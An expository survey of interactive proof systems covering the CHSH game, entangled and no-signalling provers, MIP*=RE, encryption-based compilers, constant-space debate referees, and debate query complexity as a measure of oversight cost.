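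All these results assume that the provers share only ordinary random bits. Ito and Vidick (2012) proved in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* that every problem in NEXP still has a multi-prover interactive proof when the provers also share entangled particles.

### What the honest provers must compute

For a problem in EXP, honest provers need only exponential time, as in the refereed game. A deterministic machine solves the problem, so there is only one correct computation table, and each prover can compute any entry by running the machine.

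An input to a NEXP problem may have many valid proofs, and both provers must answer from the same one. They can agree to use the proof that comes first in dictionary order. An EXP^NP machine can find this proof bit by bit by asking its NP oracle questions of exponential length. Babai and colleagues credit this bound on the provers' power to Gábor Tardos. They do not know whether provers that can only decide problems in NEXP would suffice. The provers could also agree on a proof before the questioning, but only if they already know the input.

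Honest provers for EXP need only the power to solve problems in EXP, so their proof system can also be used to check programs. Suppose a program is meant to solve one of the hardest problems in EXP, and a user wants to check its output on a particular input. The program can play the part of the provers, because their answers are themselves answers to instances of such a problem. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it acts as a fixed table, and the user needs no second prover to keep it consistent. Such a program will almost certainly fail the check if it errs on the input, whatever it outputs elsewhere. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had introduced checkers of this kind for programs in general.

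## What isolated provers may share: random bits, entanglement and no-signalling correlations

In the proof that isolated provers reach NEXP, the provers may share random bits before the questioning. Provers could also share entangled particles, and theorists have studied still stronger no-signalling correlations, limited only by the rule that no prover's answer may reveal the other's question. Each resource affects both how well dishonest provers can coordinate and what honest provers can prove.

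### The CHSH game

A small game shows how much each resource helps the provers. It comes from an inequality that Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published in 1969. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a game for two cooperating players. The referee tosses two fair coins and sends the bit s to the first prover and the bit t to the second. They reply with bits a and b. If s and t are both 1, the provers win by giving different answers; otherwise, they win by giving the same answer.

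A fixed plan for this game consists of four bits: the first prover's answers a₀ and a₁ to the questions 0 and 1, and the second prover's answers b₀ and b₁. A plan that always wins would need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The three equations make all four bits equal, which contradicts the last condition, so every plan fails for at least one of the four question pairs. Always answering 0 fails for only one, so the best fixed plan wins with probability 75%.

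Shared random bits do not raise the provers' best chance of winning. Suppose the provers use a shared random string r to choose a plan, and the plan for r wins with probability w(r). Their overall chance of winning is the average of w(r), which cannot exceed its largest value, so they would do at least as well by fixing the best r in advance. This holds for any referee and any number of rounds, even if the random bits come from a seed shared by copies of one AI model. It also holds for coins that each prover tosses alone, since the provers could toss them beforehand. The class of provable claims is therefore NEXP with or without shared random bits.

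Shared secret random bits are more useful when someone else is trying to guess them. A rock-paper-scissors team needs them because opponents can exploit a fixed plan, and honest provers need them to commit to a bit without revealing it to the referee.

### What entangled particles add

Two entangled particles give correlated results when measured, even if they are far apart. In the strategy that Cleve and colleagues describe, each prover holds one quantum bit of an entangled pair and can measure it at any angle, getting 0 or 1. If the provers measure at angles α and β, their results agree with probability cos²(α − β). Each result on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other prover does, so the provers cannot use the particles to communicate.

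The first prover measures at 0° if s = 0 and at 45° if s = 1. The second measures at 22.5° if t = 0 and at −22.5° if t = 1. Each prover sends its result to the referee as its answer. When at least one question is 0, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the answers agree with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 85.4%. When both questions are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the answers differ with the same probability. The provers therefore win about 85.4% of the time whatever the referee asks.

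No other entangled strategy does better. By a theorem of Tsirelson, for any entangled strategy with one-bit answers there are vectors of length 1, one for each question to each prover, such that the answers to two questions agree with probability (1 + u·v)/2, where u and v are the vectors for the two questions. If u₀ and u₁ belong to the first prover and v₀ and v₁ to the second, the chance of winning is

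1/2 + [u₀·(v₀ + v₁) + u₁·(v₀ − v₁)]/8.

Since u₀ and u₁ have length 1, the bracket is at most |v₀ + v₁| + |v₀ − v₁|. The squares of these two lengths add up to 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The chance of winning is therefore at most 1/2 + √2/4, which is the same 85.4%.

When the referee plays several copies of the CHSH game at once, ordinary provers can gain by coordinating their answers across copies, but entangled provers cannot. Suppose the provers must win both of two copies. Ordinary provers succeed with probability 9/16 if they use the best fixed plan in each copy separately. They reach 10/16 if the first prover answers 0, 1 when both its questions are 1, the second answers 1, 0 when both its questions are 1, and each answers 0, 0 otherwise. *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) restates the known result that entangled provers' best chance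 of winning all copies is exactly the product of their best chances in each copy, which is about 73% for two copies.

### Perfect play without a message

Suppose a device gave both provers the same random bit if s or t is 0, and opposite random bits if both are 1. The provers would always win. Each prover's answer alone would still be a uniformly random bit, so neither could learn the other's question from it.

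A strategy of this kind is called no-signalling. Let p(a, b | s, t) be the probability of the answers a and b to the questions s and t. The probability that the first prover answers a, which is the sum of p(a, b | s, t) over all b, must not depend on t, and the probability that the second prover answers b must not depend on s. Entangled strategies always satisfy both conditions, but some strategies that satisfy them cannot be carried out with entangled particles, as the bound of 85.4% shows.

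Two provers could imitate the device by telephone. The first tosses a coin to choose its answer and tells the second both its question and its answer, and the second then gives the answer that wins. The provers have communicated, but neither answer alone shows this. The no-signalling conditions therefore limit only what each answer reveals by itself, not how the provers produce it.

The table compares the three resources. The classes apply when the provers may use the resource whether they are honest or not.

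| What the provers share | Best chance in the CHSH game | Two provers, one round | Polynomially many provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 75% | NEXP | NEXP |
| Entangled particles | 85.4% | RE | RE |
| Any no-signalling correlation | 100% | PSPACE | EXP |

RE contains the problems whose yes-answers a machine can confirm in finite time, with no limit on how long it takes. It includes problems that no machine can solve, so entanglement greatly enlarges the class of problems that isolated provers can prove to a verifier, while the stronger no-signalling correlations shrink that class.

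The classes don't follow the order of the winning chances because a better resource raises the best chance of winning on yes-inputs and no-inputs alike. It may let lying provers pass a test on a no-input that used to catch them, but it may also let honest provers pass harder tests on yes-inputs, which the referee can then set. For example, a referee could play the CHSH game 10,000 times in a row and accept if the provers win at least 8,000 times. Provers with only random bits pass with probability below e^−50, while entangled provers can pass almost certainly, so the referee can use this test to check that the provers share entanglement.

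### Old checks that entangled provers defeat

The proof that isolated provers reach NEXP relies on a consistency check, in which the referee asks one prover several questions and the other just one of them. Cleve and colleagues showed that entangled provers can defeat this check.

One example uses a 3 × 3 square of bits in which every row must have an even sum and every column an odd sum. No such square exists, because the rows would make the total even and the columns would make it odd. The referee asks the first prover for the three bits of a random row or column, which must have the right sum, and asks the second prover for one of those three bits, chosen at random. If the second prover answers from a fixed square, at least one of the six sums in that square is wrong. The referee picks that row or column with probability at least 1/6. The first prover must then change at least one bit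 to correct the sum, and the referee notices with probability at least 1/3, so the provers lose with probability at least 1/18.

Provers who share two entangled pairs win every time. Each cell of the square corresponds to a measurement on a prover's two particles. The three measurements in any row or column don't disturb one another, and their results always have the right sum. If both provers measure the same cell, their results match. A prover never holds all nine bits at the same time, because measurements from different rows and columns can disturb one another, so there is no contradiction.

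Cleve and colleagues write the six conditions as a formula with 24 clauses. The referee asks one prover for the values of the variables in a random clause, and the other for the value of one of those variables. Entangled provers can always pass, even though the formula has no solution. Provers who answer from a fixed plan fail at least once in 72 games on average.

Another result in the same paper concerns XOR games, such as the CHSH game, in which each prover answers with one bit and the referee looks only at whether the bits are equal. If the provers share only random bits, one-round proofs of this type can still decide every problem in NEXP, provided the referee accepts yes-inputs with probability 12/16 and no-inputs with probability only slightly above 11/16. If the provers share entanglement, these proofs can decide only problems in EXP. In both cases, the provers' strategies can be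 described by vectors, as in Tsirelson's theorem. Without entanglement, the vectors can only be the numbers 1 and −1, and finding the best choice is NP-hard. With entanglement, they can point in any direction, and a semidefinite programme finds the best ones efficiently. For a proof system, this programme has exponential size, so solving it takes exponential time. Ito and Vidick report that later work lowered the bound to PSPACE.

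Some XOR games remain useful to the referee even when the provers share entanglement. Suppose two provers claim that a ring of 101 nodes can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible for an odd number of nodes. The referee asks each prover for the colour of one node, and the two nodes are either the same or neighbours. Provers with a fixed plan fail at least once in 202 games on average, while the best entangled strategy fails about once in 16,500. Cleve and colleagues prove that in XOR games with a high classical value, entanglement can reduce the failure rate to roughly its square but no further. The referee can therefore still detect the false claim by playing more games.

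### Proofs for NEXP that survive entanglement

For years, nobody knew whether entangled provers could prove more than a single prover can, and so whether their class was larger than PSPACE. Ito and Vidick showed that entangled provers can still prove every claim in NEXP, using a four-prover version of Babai and colleagues' protocol. One prover handles the sum over all clauses. The other three take the multilinearity test or give the values that the referee needs at the end.

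In this version of the test, the referee either sends all three provers the same point and requires equal answers, or sends each a different point on one line and checks that the answers fit a linear function. Without entanglement, one can analyse the test by fixing the provers' random bits and studying the resulting tables of answers. This doesn't work with entanglement, because the answers don't exist before the measurements. Ito and Vidick proved that three entangled provers who pass with high probability behave almost as if they had used shared random bits to pick one multilinear function and answered every question from it. The fourth prover then has no one with whom it could use entanglement to correlate its answers, so the whole protocol reduces to the case without entanglement.

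Honest provers don't need entanglement in this protocol. It therefore shows that entanglement does not weaken the proofs, but not that it strengthens them.

### Letting the provers write the questions

The referee can also use the provers' entanglement. According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Proofs* (2015), the strategy described above is essentially the only way to win the CHSH game with probability 85.4%, and any strategy that nearly reaches this score must be close to that strategy. This property, called rigidity, lets a referee without quantum equipment tell from the provers' score which particles they hold and how they measure them.

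The referee can use this control to save work. Two provers who measure an entangled pair at the same angle get the same random result, so they can generate random questions too long for the referee to write down. Further tests check that they used the right measurements and did not learn more about each other's questions than the game allows. Natarajan and Wright used this technique, called introspection, to show in 2019 that entangled provers can prove every claim in NEEXP, the class like NEXP but with doubly exponential time. NEEXP is known to be larger than NEXP, so entanglement provably increases what isolated provers can prove.

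*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) determined the exact power of entangled provers. MIP* is the class of problems that have multi-prover proofs with entangled provers. It is easy to show that MIP* is contained in RE. A machine can search through entangled strategies with more and more particles and ever finer precision, and stop if it finds one that makes the referee accept with high enough probability. On a no-input the search never ends, but RE only requires the machine to stop on yes-inputs.

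For the other half, Ji and colleagues construct a proof system for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No machine can solve this problem in general, and it is among the hardest in RE. They turn each program into a one-round game for two provers. Entangled provers can win with certainty if the program stops, and with probability at most 1/2 if it never does.

The main tool is a compression procedure that turns a series of games, numbered by size, into a new series in which game n stands in for the old game 2^n. The referee's work in the new game is polynomial in n, while the old game needed exponentially more. If the provers could win the old game with certainty, they can win the new one with certainty too, and if they could win the old one with probability at most 1/2, the same limit holds for the new one. The procedure shortens the questions by introspection,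 and it shortens the answers by asking the provers for a short proof that longer answers would have satisfied the referee. Playing copies in parallel then restores the gap between the two cases.

Ji and colleagues apply this procedure to a game that refers to itself. In game n, the referee runs the program for n steps and accepts if it stops. Otherwise, the referee plays the compressed version of game 2^n. Starting from game 1, this leads to games 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. If the program stops after 1,000 steps, the provers win game 65,536 automatically, so they can win game 16 with certainty, and therefore also games 4, 2 and 1.

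If the program never stops, no game in the chain ends this way. The compression procedure also guarantees that winning a compressed game with probability 1/2 or more takes at least as much entanglement as winning the game it stands for, and at least an amount that grows doubly exponentially with n. Applying this along the chain shows that no finite amount of entanglement is enough for the provers to win game 1 with probability above 1/2.

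The provers need an unlimited supply of entanglement for the class to reach RE. Kobayashi and Matsumoto had shown that the class stays within NEXP if the provers may share only polynomially many quantum bits. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) reports that the class is still RE if the referee is a quantum computer and exchanges quantum messages with entangled provers.

The proof is long and complicated, but Ji and colleagues have used language models to formalise the main theorem in Lean, a system in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They note that the formal version differs from the written one in minor ways.

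The result also shows that two definitions of isolation in quantum theory are not equivalent. Under the usual definition, each prover measures only its own particles. The other requires only that the order in which the two provers measure make no difference. Tsirelson at first claimed that the two definitions allow the same correlations. Ji and colleagues found a game that provers can win with certainty under the second definition but with probability at most 1/2 under the first. This also refuted a conjecture in pure mathematics that Connes posed in 1976. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves that provers under the second definition can prove exactly the claims in coRE, which is RE with the yes and no answers exchanged. They can therefore prove that a program never stops, which provers with separate particles cannot.

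### Why no-signalling provers are easier to analyse

If one prover receives a clause and the other receives one of its variables, no-signalling provers can win the clause game every time, even if the formula has no solution. For the clause "x = 1 or y = 1 or z = 1", the first prover answers 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 1, each with probability 1/2. Both answers satisfy the clause, and each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second prover gives the value that its variable has in the first prover's answer. Every clause with three different variables has two opposite satisfying answers like these, so the second prover's answer is a fair coin toss whichever clause the first prover received.

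The no-signalling provers succeed because their answers have to be consistent only for the questions the referee actually asks, and don't have to come from a single assignment. This also makes their best strategy easier to compute. The probabilities p(a, b | s, t) must be nonnegative, add up to 1 for each pair of questions, and satisfy the two no-signalling conditions. These constraints and the chance of winning are all linear in these probabilities, so finding the best strategy is a linear programme, whereas finding the best fixed plan is NP-hard.

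If each message has 1,000 bits, the programme has 2^4000 variables. A machine can solve it in exponential time, which gives Preda's bound of EXP for two provers and one round. Ito lowered this bound to PSPACE in *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers*. He replaced the no-signalling equations with upper limits so that he could write the programme with only nonnegative coefficients. A solution may then leave some probability unassigned, but the provers can distribute the remainder without lowering their chance of winning. A parallel algorithm can approximate such programmes in a number of steps polynomial in the logarithm of their size, and a machine with polynomial memory can simulate this algorithm.

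The PSPACE upper bound for two no-signalling provers and one round is exact. Cai, Condon and Lipton designed a two-prover, one-round proof for every problem in PSPACE, and Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto showed that it remains sound against no-signalling provers. One-round proofs with a single prover can't handle every PSPACE problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, so even this weak form of isolation helps the referee.

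*Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (2019) extends Ito's upper bound to a very slowly growing number of provers. In *How to Delegate Computations*, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013) prove that with polynomially many no-signalling provers, the referee can verify exactly the problems in EXP. The upper bound again comes from solving a linear programme of exponential size. For the lower bound, the referee checks the computation table of a deterministic machine, whose first row is fixed by the input. The referee requires answers about neighbouring entries to be consistent, so correct answers in one row lead to correct answers in the next. A formula for a NEXP problem has no such starting point, so the provers in the clause game can give every variable a random value.

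Gutoski studied no-signalling provers who face opponents. Two teams of two provers argue for opposite answers, and the referee sends each of the four a question and receives an answer. The class is again PSPACE, the same as for one prover on each side, so the referee gains nothing from separating teammates if their answers may have any no-signalling correlation. Ito's method doesn't carry over, because the programme for two teams is unlikely to have the special form that the parallel algorithm needs. Gutoski instead uses repeated play with multiplicative weights and penalizes violations of the no-signalling conditions, as his algorithm with Wu for quantum games penalizes violations of its own constraints.

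### Encryption in place of walls

A referee with only one prover can try to isolate parts of it from one another by encrypting the questions. Aiello and others suggested this in 2000, without proving it secure. Their method uses private information retrieval, a way to read a database entry without revealing to the database's owner which entry was read.

A one-round proof with several provers can be turned into a protocol with a single prover. The referee draws a question for each original prover, turns each question into a retrieval request with its own secret key, and sends all the requests to the single prover. For each original prover, the single prover writes out a table of answers to all possible questions and processes the matching request on this table. The referee decodes the replies and decides as in the original proof.

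A dishonest prover sees all the requests together, so it can let its reply to one depend on another. But if the decoded answer to the first question changed noticeably when the referee changed the second, an attacker could use the prover to break the encryption of the second question. The attacker would create the first request itself, so that it could decode the reply and see how the answer changes. If the encryption is secure, the decoded answers therefore satisfy the no-signalling conditions almost exactly. They need not come from fixed tables, because the prover might still correlate them without revealing anything. So Kalai and colleagues proved the method secure for proofs in which no-signalling provers cannot cheat, and then constructed such proofs.

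For any problem that a machine can solve in t steps, this gives a protocol with one message in each direction. The prover's work is polynomial in t, and the referee's is roughly the length of the input times a factor polynomial in the logarithm of t. The protocol assumes that the retrieval method is secure even against attackers whose running time is nearly exponential in the length of the key. It also assumes that the prover has limited computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could read all the questions, leaving the referee with only a single prover in a single round.

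A method from 2023 does the same for entangled provers. Researchers call it the KLVY compiler, after the initials of its inventors, and it turns any game for isolated players into a conversation with one prover. For the CHSH game, it has two rounds:

1. The referee sends s in encrypted form. The prover computes its answer a without decrypting s, and returns a in encrypted form.
2. The referee sends t openly, and the prover returns b openly.

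The referee then decrypts a and checks whether the prover has won. This requires quantum homomorphic encryption, which lets the prover run a quantum computation on encrypted data. An honest quantum prover keeps both halves of an entangled pair, measures one under encryption in the first round and the other in the second, and wins with probability 85.4%.

A prover without a quantum computer cannot exceed 75% by more than a negligible amount. We could copy its state after the first round and ask one copy t = 0 and the other t = 1, so its answers to both questions are already fixed by then. The prover doesn't know s, so these answers can't depend noticeably on s. Two isolated provers could therefore have produced such answers from shared random bits.

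This argument fails for quantum provers, because a quantum state cannot be copied and measuring it for one question may spoil it for the other. *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025) explains that the main open question about the method was whether a dishonest quantum prover could score higher than entangled provers. Researchers first ruled this out for particular two-player games. Kulpe and colleagues then found a general bound for two players, which holds in the limit of ever longer keys, and *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* (2025) extends it to any number of players.

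*A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games* (2025) points out that a bound in the limit doesn't tell the referee how much a prover could gain with a key of a given length. *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* gives explicit bounds for any number of players. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) generalises the compiler so that it no longer depends on homomorphic encryption. The compiler can instead use any protocol that lets a user with an ordinary computer have a quantum computer carry out a calculation without revealing what is being calculated.

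The general bound on a single prover answering encrypted questions uses the second quantum definition of isolation, which requires only that the order of measurement not matter. For the CHSH game, both definitions give 85.4%, so encrypting the questions works as well as keeping two provers in separate rooms. For the game that Ji and colleagues found, the bound is 100%, although provers with separate particles win with probability at most 1/2. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that the single prover could win that game far more often than two separated provers.

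## Referees with little memory or little reading time

The referees in the earlier sections can store and read every message they receive, but a person judging a long debate can do neither. Theorists have studied referees that remember almost nothing or read only a few bits, and many of these can still decide every problem in PSPACE.

### A referee with constant memory

A constant-space referee has a fixed number of internal states, however long the input is. It can toss coins and move back and forth over the input one symbol at a time, but it has nowhere to write, so it cannot store its position on a long input.

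A prover can make up for some of this weakness. Condon's *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* illustrates this with a protocol by Dwork and Stockmeyer for palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. The prover sends the input string over and over. Before each copy, the referee secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to compare the copy with the input from left to right or from right to left. If the input is not a palindrome, these two readings differ, so anything the prover sends fails at least one comparison. The referee therefore catches a false claim with probability at least 1/2 on each copy, and the chance of missing it on all of 20 copies is at most about one in a million. The same referee cannot recognise palindromes without a prover, or with a prover that sees its coins.

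A referee that cannot count its steps may run forever, so the results depend on whether an endless run on a no-input counts as an error. Under the weak definition, only a wrong acceptance counts. A single prover can then convince a constant-space referee that a given program halts, so the class includes the halting problem. Under the strong definition, an endless run also counts, and Condon gives only bounds for one prover. The class contains E, the problems that a machine solves in 2^(cn) steps for some constant c on inputs of length n, but the best known upper bound is far higher, and the referee may need doubly exponential time.

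### Debates with a silent referee

*Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) studies debates in which the referee asks no questions. The referee reads symbols alternately from the yes-prover and the no-prover and cannot go back. The debate is open if the yes-prover sees everything the no-prover writes. In other versions, the no-prover hides some or all of its messages. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz) compares these versions to a debate with a deaf prover, who learns only what the opponent chooses to write on a board.

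The table shows which problems such a referee can decide. NSPACE(n) contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to the input length.

| Referee | Yes-prover sees everything | Yes-prover sees nothing | Yes-prover sees part | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant memory, no coins | regular languages | NSPACE(n) | E | no bound |
| Constant memory, constant number of coins | P | PSPACE | EXP | no bound |
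| Logarithmic memory, constant number of coins | P | PSPACE | EXP | polynomial in the first case, exponential in the others |
| Logarithmic memory, any number of coins | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE | polynomial |

An open debate doesn't help a referee with constant memory that tosses no coins, because the referee can still recognise only regular languages, which it can recognise without a debate. A few coin tosses, whose number doesn't grow with the input, make it as powerful as a coinless referee with logarithmic memory.

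### How a few coins replace memory

The proof that constant memory is enough for P uses automata with several reading heads, whose positions can serve as a small memory. On an input of 1,000 symbols, each position holds about ten bits, so four heads hold about 40. King proved that games on such automata, in which the provers take turns choosing the next step, decide exactly the problems in P. The referee has only one head, so it can't follow the game alone.

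The yes-prover therefore reports at each step which symbols all the heads are reading. The referee secretly chooses one of these heads at the start, follows it with its own head, and rejects if the yes-prover misreports what the chosen head is reading. On a yes-input, the yes-prover can tell the truth throughout and win. On a no-input, it has to lie about some head, and if there are four heads, the referee is following that head with probability at least 1/4.

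If the referee misses the lie, the yes-prover can steer the game into an endless loop. Repeating the game makes wrong acceptance as unlikely as desired, but it doesn't prevent loops, and after a loop the next repetition never starts. If endless runs count as errors, Demirci and Say's construction for four heads errs with probability 15/32, which is hardly better than guessing.

Gezer's *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) solves this problem by letting the no-prover concede a round. The no-prover sees all the reports and knows where the heads are, so it notices the first false report and stops the round there. If the referee was following the misreported head, it has caught the lie too and rejects. Otherwise the yes-prover wins the round, and a new one begins with fresh coins. A lying yes-prover must get through every round undetected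 to be accepted. For four heads and an error of 1%, Gezer's formulas give 35 rounds with two coin tosses each, or 70 tosses for inputs of any length. On a yes-input, conceding only helps the honest yes-prover, so the no-prover gains nothing by it.

The positions of half the heads are the digits of a counter, and the automaton rejects when the counter runs out. The debate therefore ends in polynomial time if the prover on the true side follows its strategy, whatever the other prover does. But the debate may run forever if the no-prover notices a lie and plays on, and Gezer leaves open whether some protocol of this kind always stops. The method also doesn't carry over directly to debates with hidden messages. There, the no-prover's secret moves change the heads' positions, so only the no-prover can report what the heads read, and nobody else can object to a false report.

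### One prover keeps the memory

A referee with logarithmic memory can decide any problem in PSPACE by having the no-prover write out the contents of a memory too large for the referee to store. Suppose the provers play a game on a machine that runs for 1,000 steps and uses 1,000 memory cells. They take turns choosing the machine's moves, and after each step the no-prover writes down the contents of all the cells.

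The referee picks a random position at the start, say 417, and keeps it secret. In each copy of the memory, it reads only cells 417 to 419 and checks them against the same cells in the next copy. Each step of the machine changes the memory only near its head, so a false copy contains an error in at least one window of three cells. If the referee finds an error, it accepts, because the no-prover has lied. Otherwise the provers play again, and the referee rejects if the no-prover wins every game.

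The referee misses a single false step with probability at most 999/1,000. After 5,000 games, the chance that it has missed every lie is below 1%. The referee has to remember only a few counters and symbols, but it reads about five billion symbols in all.

The position must stay secret, since otherwise the no-prover could put its errors elsewhere. *Probabilistic game automata* (Condon and Ladner, 1988) studies games with coin tosses on a single machine. Demirci and Say point out that such models sometimes merge the referee with the no-prover, who then sees every coin. They cite a result by Condon that open debates lie within NP if the referee has logarithmic memory and both provers see its coins. Secret coins raise the class to PSPACE, which is larger unless NP equals PSPACE.

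### Games that no algorithm can solve

A game with a constant number of positions can last forever, but an algorithm can still find the winner if one player lacks information and the opponent sees everything. The algorithm tracks the set of positions consistent with what the uninformed player has seen. A game with ten positions has at most 1,024 such sets, so the algorithm can examine them all. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of positions, which explains why hidden messages lead to exponentially larger classes in the first rows of the table.

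Peterson and Reif showed that this approach fails for teams. Suppose two partners each dictate the record of a program's run, which is a copy of its memory after every step. Each partner hears only requests for the next symbol and doesn't know how far the other has got. Their opponent secretly picks one of two tests. In the first, the partners dictate in step, and the referee checks that their symbols match. In the second, one partner is one copy ahead, and the referee checks that each copy this partner dictates follows from the one the other is dictating. In both, the referee also checks the beginning of the record. The team wins if the record reaches the end of the run without a failed check.

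Neither partner knows which test the referee is running, so each has to dictate the same symbols in both. To pass both tests with certainty, the partners must dictate the same record, and every step of it must be correct. The team can therefore guarantee a win if and only if the program stops. The referee needs only constant memory, for a few neighbouring symbols and the type of test, but no algorithm can tell in general whether the team has a winning strategy. A single player giving both dictations would know which test the referee was running and could choose false symbols that pass it.

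A referee that can flip coins can itself choose the test at random, which turns the team into a pair of isolated provers. This simple version may still never halt, because a false record can pass one of the tests forever. When failing to halt counts as an error, Condon reports that two isolated provers can prove exactly the decidable problems to a constant-space referee. If the referee must also finish in expected polynomial time, the class is exactly NEXP. A referee with polynomial memory also reaches NEXP, so the memory limit does not shrink the class in that case.

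No algorithm can always tell whether two isolated provers can convince a given constant-space referee with probability above 1/2. Such an algorithm would have a computable limit on its running time, and it would solve every decidable problem within roughly that limit, because each of these problems has a referee of fixed size. But for every computable time limit, some decidable problems take longer.

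Shamir and Feige (1992), in *Multi-oracle interactive protocols with constant space verifiers*, consider both collaborating and opposing provers. According to Condon, their results also settled a question Reif had raised about a class of "reasonable" games between two opponents with hidden information. The results imply that no algorithm can always decide whether a given player in such a game has a strategy that is expected to win.

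### Listening to a few sound bites

A referee may have enough memory but too little time to read the whole debate. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that such a referee can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of an open debate, chosen with a number of coin tosses that grows only logarithmically with the input length. Without coins, a referee that reads so few bits can decide only problems in P.

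The proof starts with the game in which the provers take turns choosing values for a formula's variables. In an ordinary transcript, each value appears once, so a referee that read only a few moves would miss most of them. Condon and colleagues have the provers restate their strategies in every move. Each move is a tree of the prover's replies to all lines of play the opponent has presented so far, so an honest prover's tree can only grow.

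The referee reads the last tree of each player. The two trees have exactly one path in common. If this path contains a value for every variable, the referee evaluates the formula. If it stops early, one of the players has stalled, and the referee reads a random earlier move of the yes-prover and the no-prover's move before it. A player is lying if its earlier tree isn't part of its final tree. If both trees pass this test, the referee checks whether the yes-prover replied to the latest challenge, and rejects if it didn't.

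With 100 variables and 20,003 moves, the referee chooses among 10,000 pairs of moves. A dishonest no-prover never succeeds, while a dishonest yes-prover can escape detection in at most 99 of these pairs and so succeeds with probability below 1%.

### From whole moves to single bits

The referee now reads only four moves, but each is long. To reduce the reading to a constant number of bits, the players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different messages differ in many places. One such code represents the bits x₁ and x₂ by the four values 0, x₂, x₁ and x₁ + x₂, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. The message 10 becomes 0011 and the message 11 becomes 0110, and these encodings differ in two of the four places. For longer messages, a code that lists the sums over all subsets of the bits makes any two encodings differ in exactly half of the places.

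Encoding a 1,000-bit message this way would require 2^1000 sums, so Condon and colleagues first replace the message with the values of a low-degree extension and use the sums only to encode each of these short values. The whole encoding has polynomial length.

In an extra move at the end, the yes-prover writes one proof for each possible series of the original referee's coin tosses. Each proof shows that the original referee would have accepted the decoded moves, or that one of the no-prover's moves that this referee would have read is too far from any proper encoding. By a theorem of Arora and others, a referee can check such a proof by reading a constant number of bits, as long as the yes-prover has encoded every move the proof concerns.

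The yes-prover therefore also has to encode the no-prover's moves itself, and it might substitute different ones. To catch this, the referee compares a random bit of what the no-prover wrote with the corresponding bit in the yes-prover's version. Proper encodings of two different moves differ in a constant fraction of places, so one comparison exposes a substitution with constant probability. A few repetitions bring the error below any fixed level.

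These debates have polynomial length, but in the first construction they are much longer than the originals. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, reduces the length to s times a factor polynomial in log s, where s is the size of the circuits that define the original debate. The referee needs little more than log₂ s coin tosses, which is slightly more than 30 for a circuit of 2^30 gates.

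### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, propose to measure how much human oversight a debate needs by the number of bits the referee has to read. In their model, two provers take turns writing bits in an open debate about the value of a function f of n input bits, one arguing for 0 and the other for 1. The referee is deterministic. It reads bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, and can choose each bit based on those it has already read.

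The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number ℓ such that, in some debate, the referee always reaches the right answer after reading at most ℓ bits if the prover on the true side plays well. The length of the transcript doesn't count toward ℓ.

The lower bound follows from counting the positions where the referee could look. It reads one bit first, one of two possible bits second, one of four third, and so on. If it reads ℓ bits, it can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions over all possible runs. If f depends on every input bit, the referee must be able to reach each of them, so ℓ has to be greater than log₂ n. For an input of a million bits, the referee must read at least 20 bits, since 2^19 − 1 is 524,287.

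The upper bound for a function with a circuit of s gates is log₂ s + 3. Suppose the circuit has 2^30 gates, or about a billion. The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. The no-prover, who claims that the output is 0, writes down the value of every gate. This takes 2^30 bits, or 128 mebibytes.
2. The yes-prover names one gate, which takes 30 bits. It may name a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if the no-prover has given it the value 1.
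3. The referee reads the name of the gate, the value that the no-prover gave it, and the values of its two inputs. It decides for the yes-prover if the value is wrong, or if the gate is the output gate and has the value 1. Otherwise it decides for the no-prover.

The referee reads 33 bits in all. If the true output is 0, an honest no-prover writes only correct values, so the yes-prover has no error to point to. If the true output is 1, the no-prover must either write a 1 at the output gate or make an error at some gate, and an honest yes-prover names that gate.

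Other debates can be much shorter. If the circuit's AND and OR gates form a tree of 30 levels, the provers can instead walk down it from the output. At an AND gate, the no-prover points to an input that it claims is 0, and at an OR gate, the yes-prover points to one that it claims is 1. After 30 one-bit moves they reach an input bit whose value decides the debate, so the referee reads 31 bits. But for a circuit with n² gates and n levels, this method needs about n bits, while the other needs only about 2 log₂ n.

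Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the gate method to the referee's own work. In any open debate with a polynomial-time referee, the no-prover can write out every step of the referee's calculation at the end, and the yes-prover can point to an error in it. The new referee reads only logarithmically many bits. This and a converse prove that such referees can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an extra hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. For the converse, the hint is a table of where the referee looks next after each possible series of bits.

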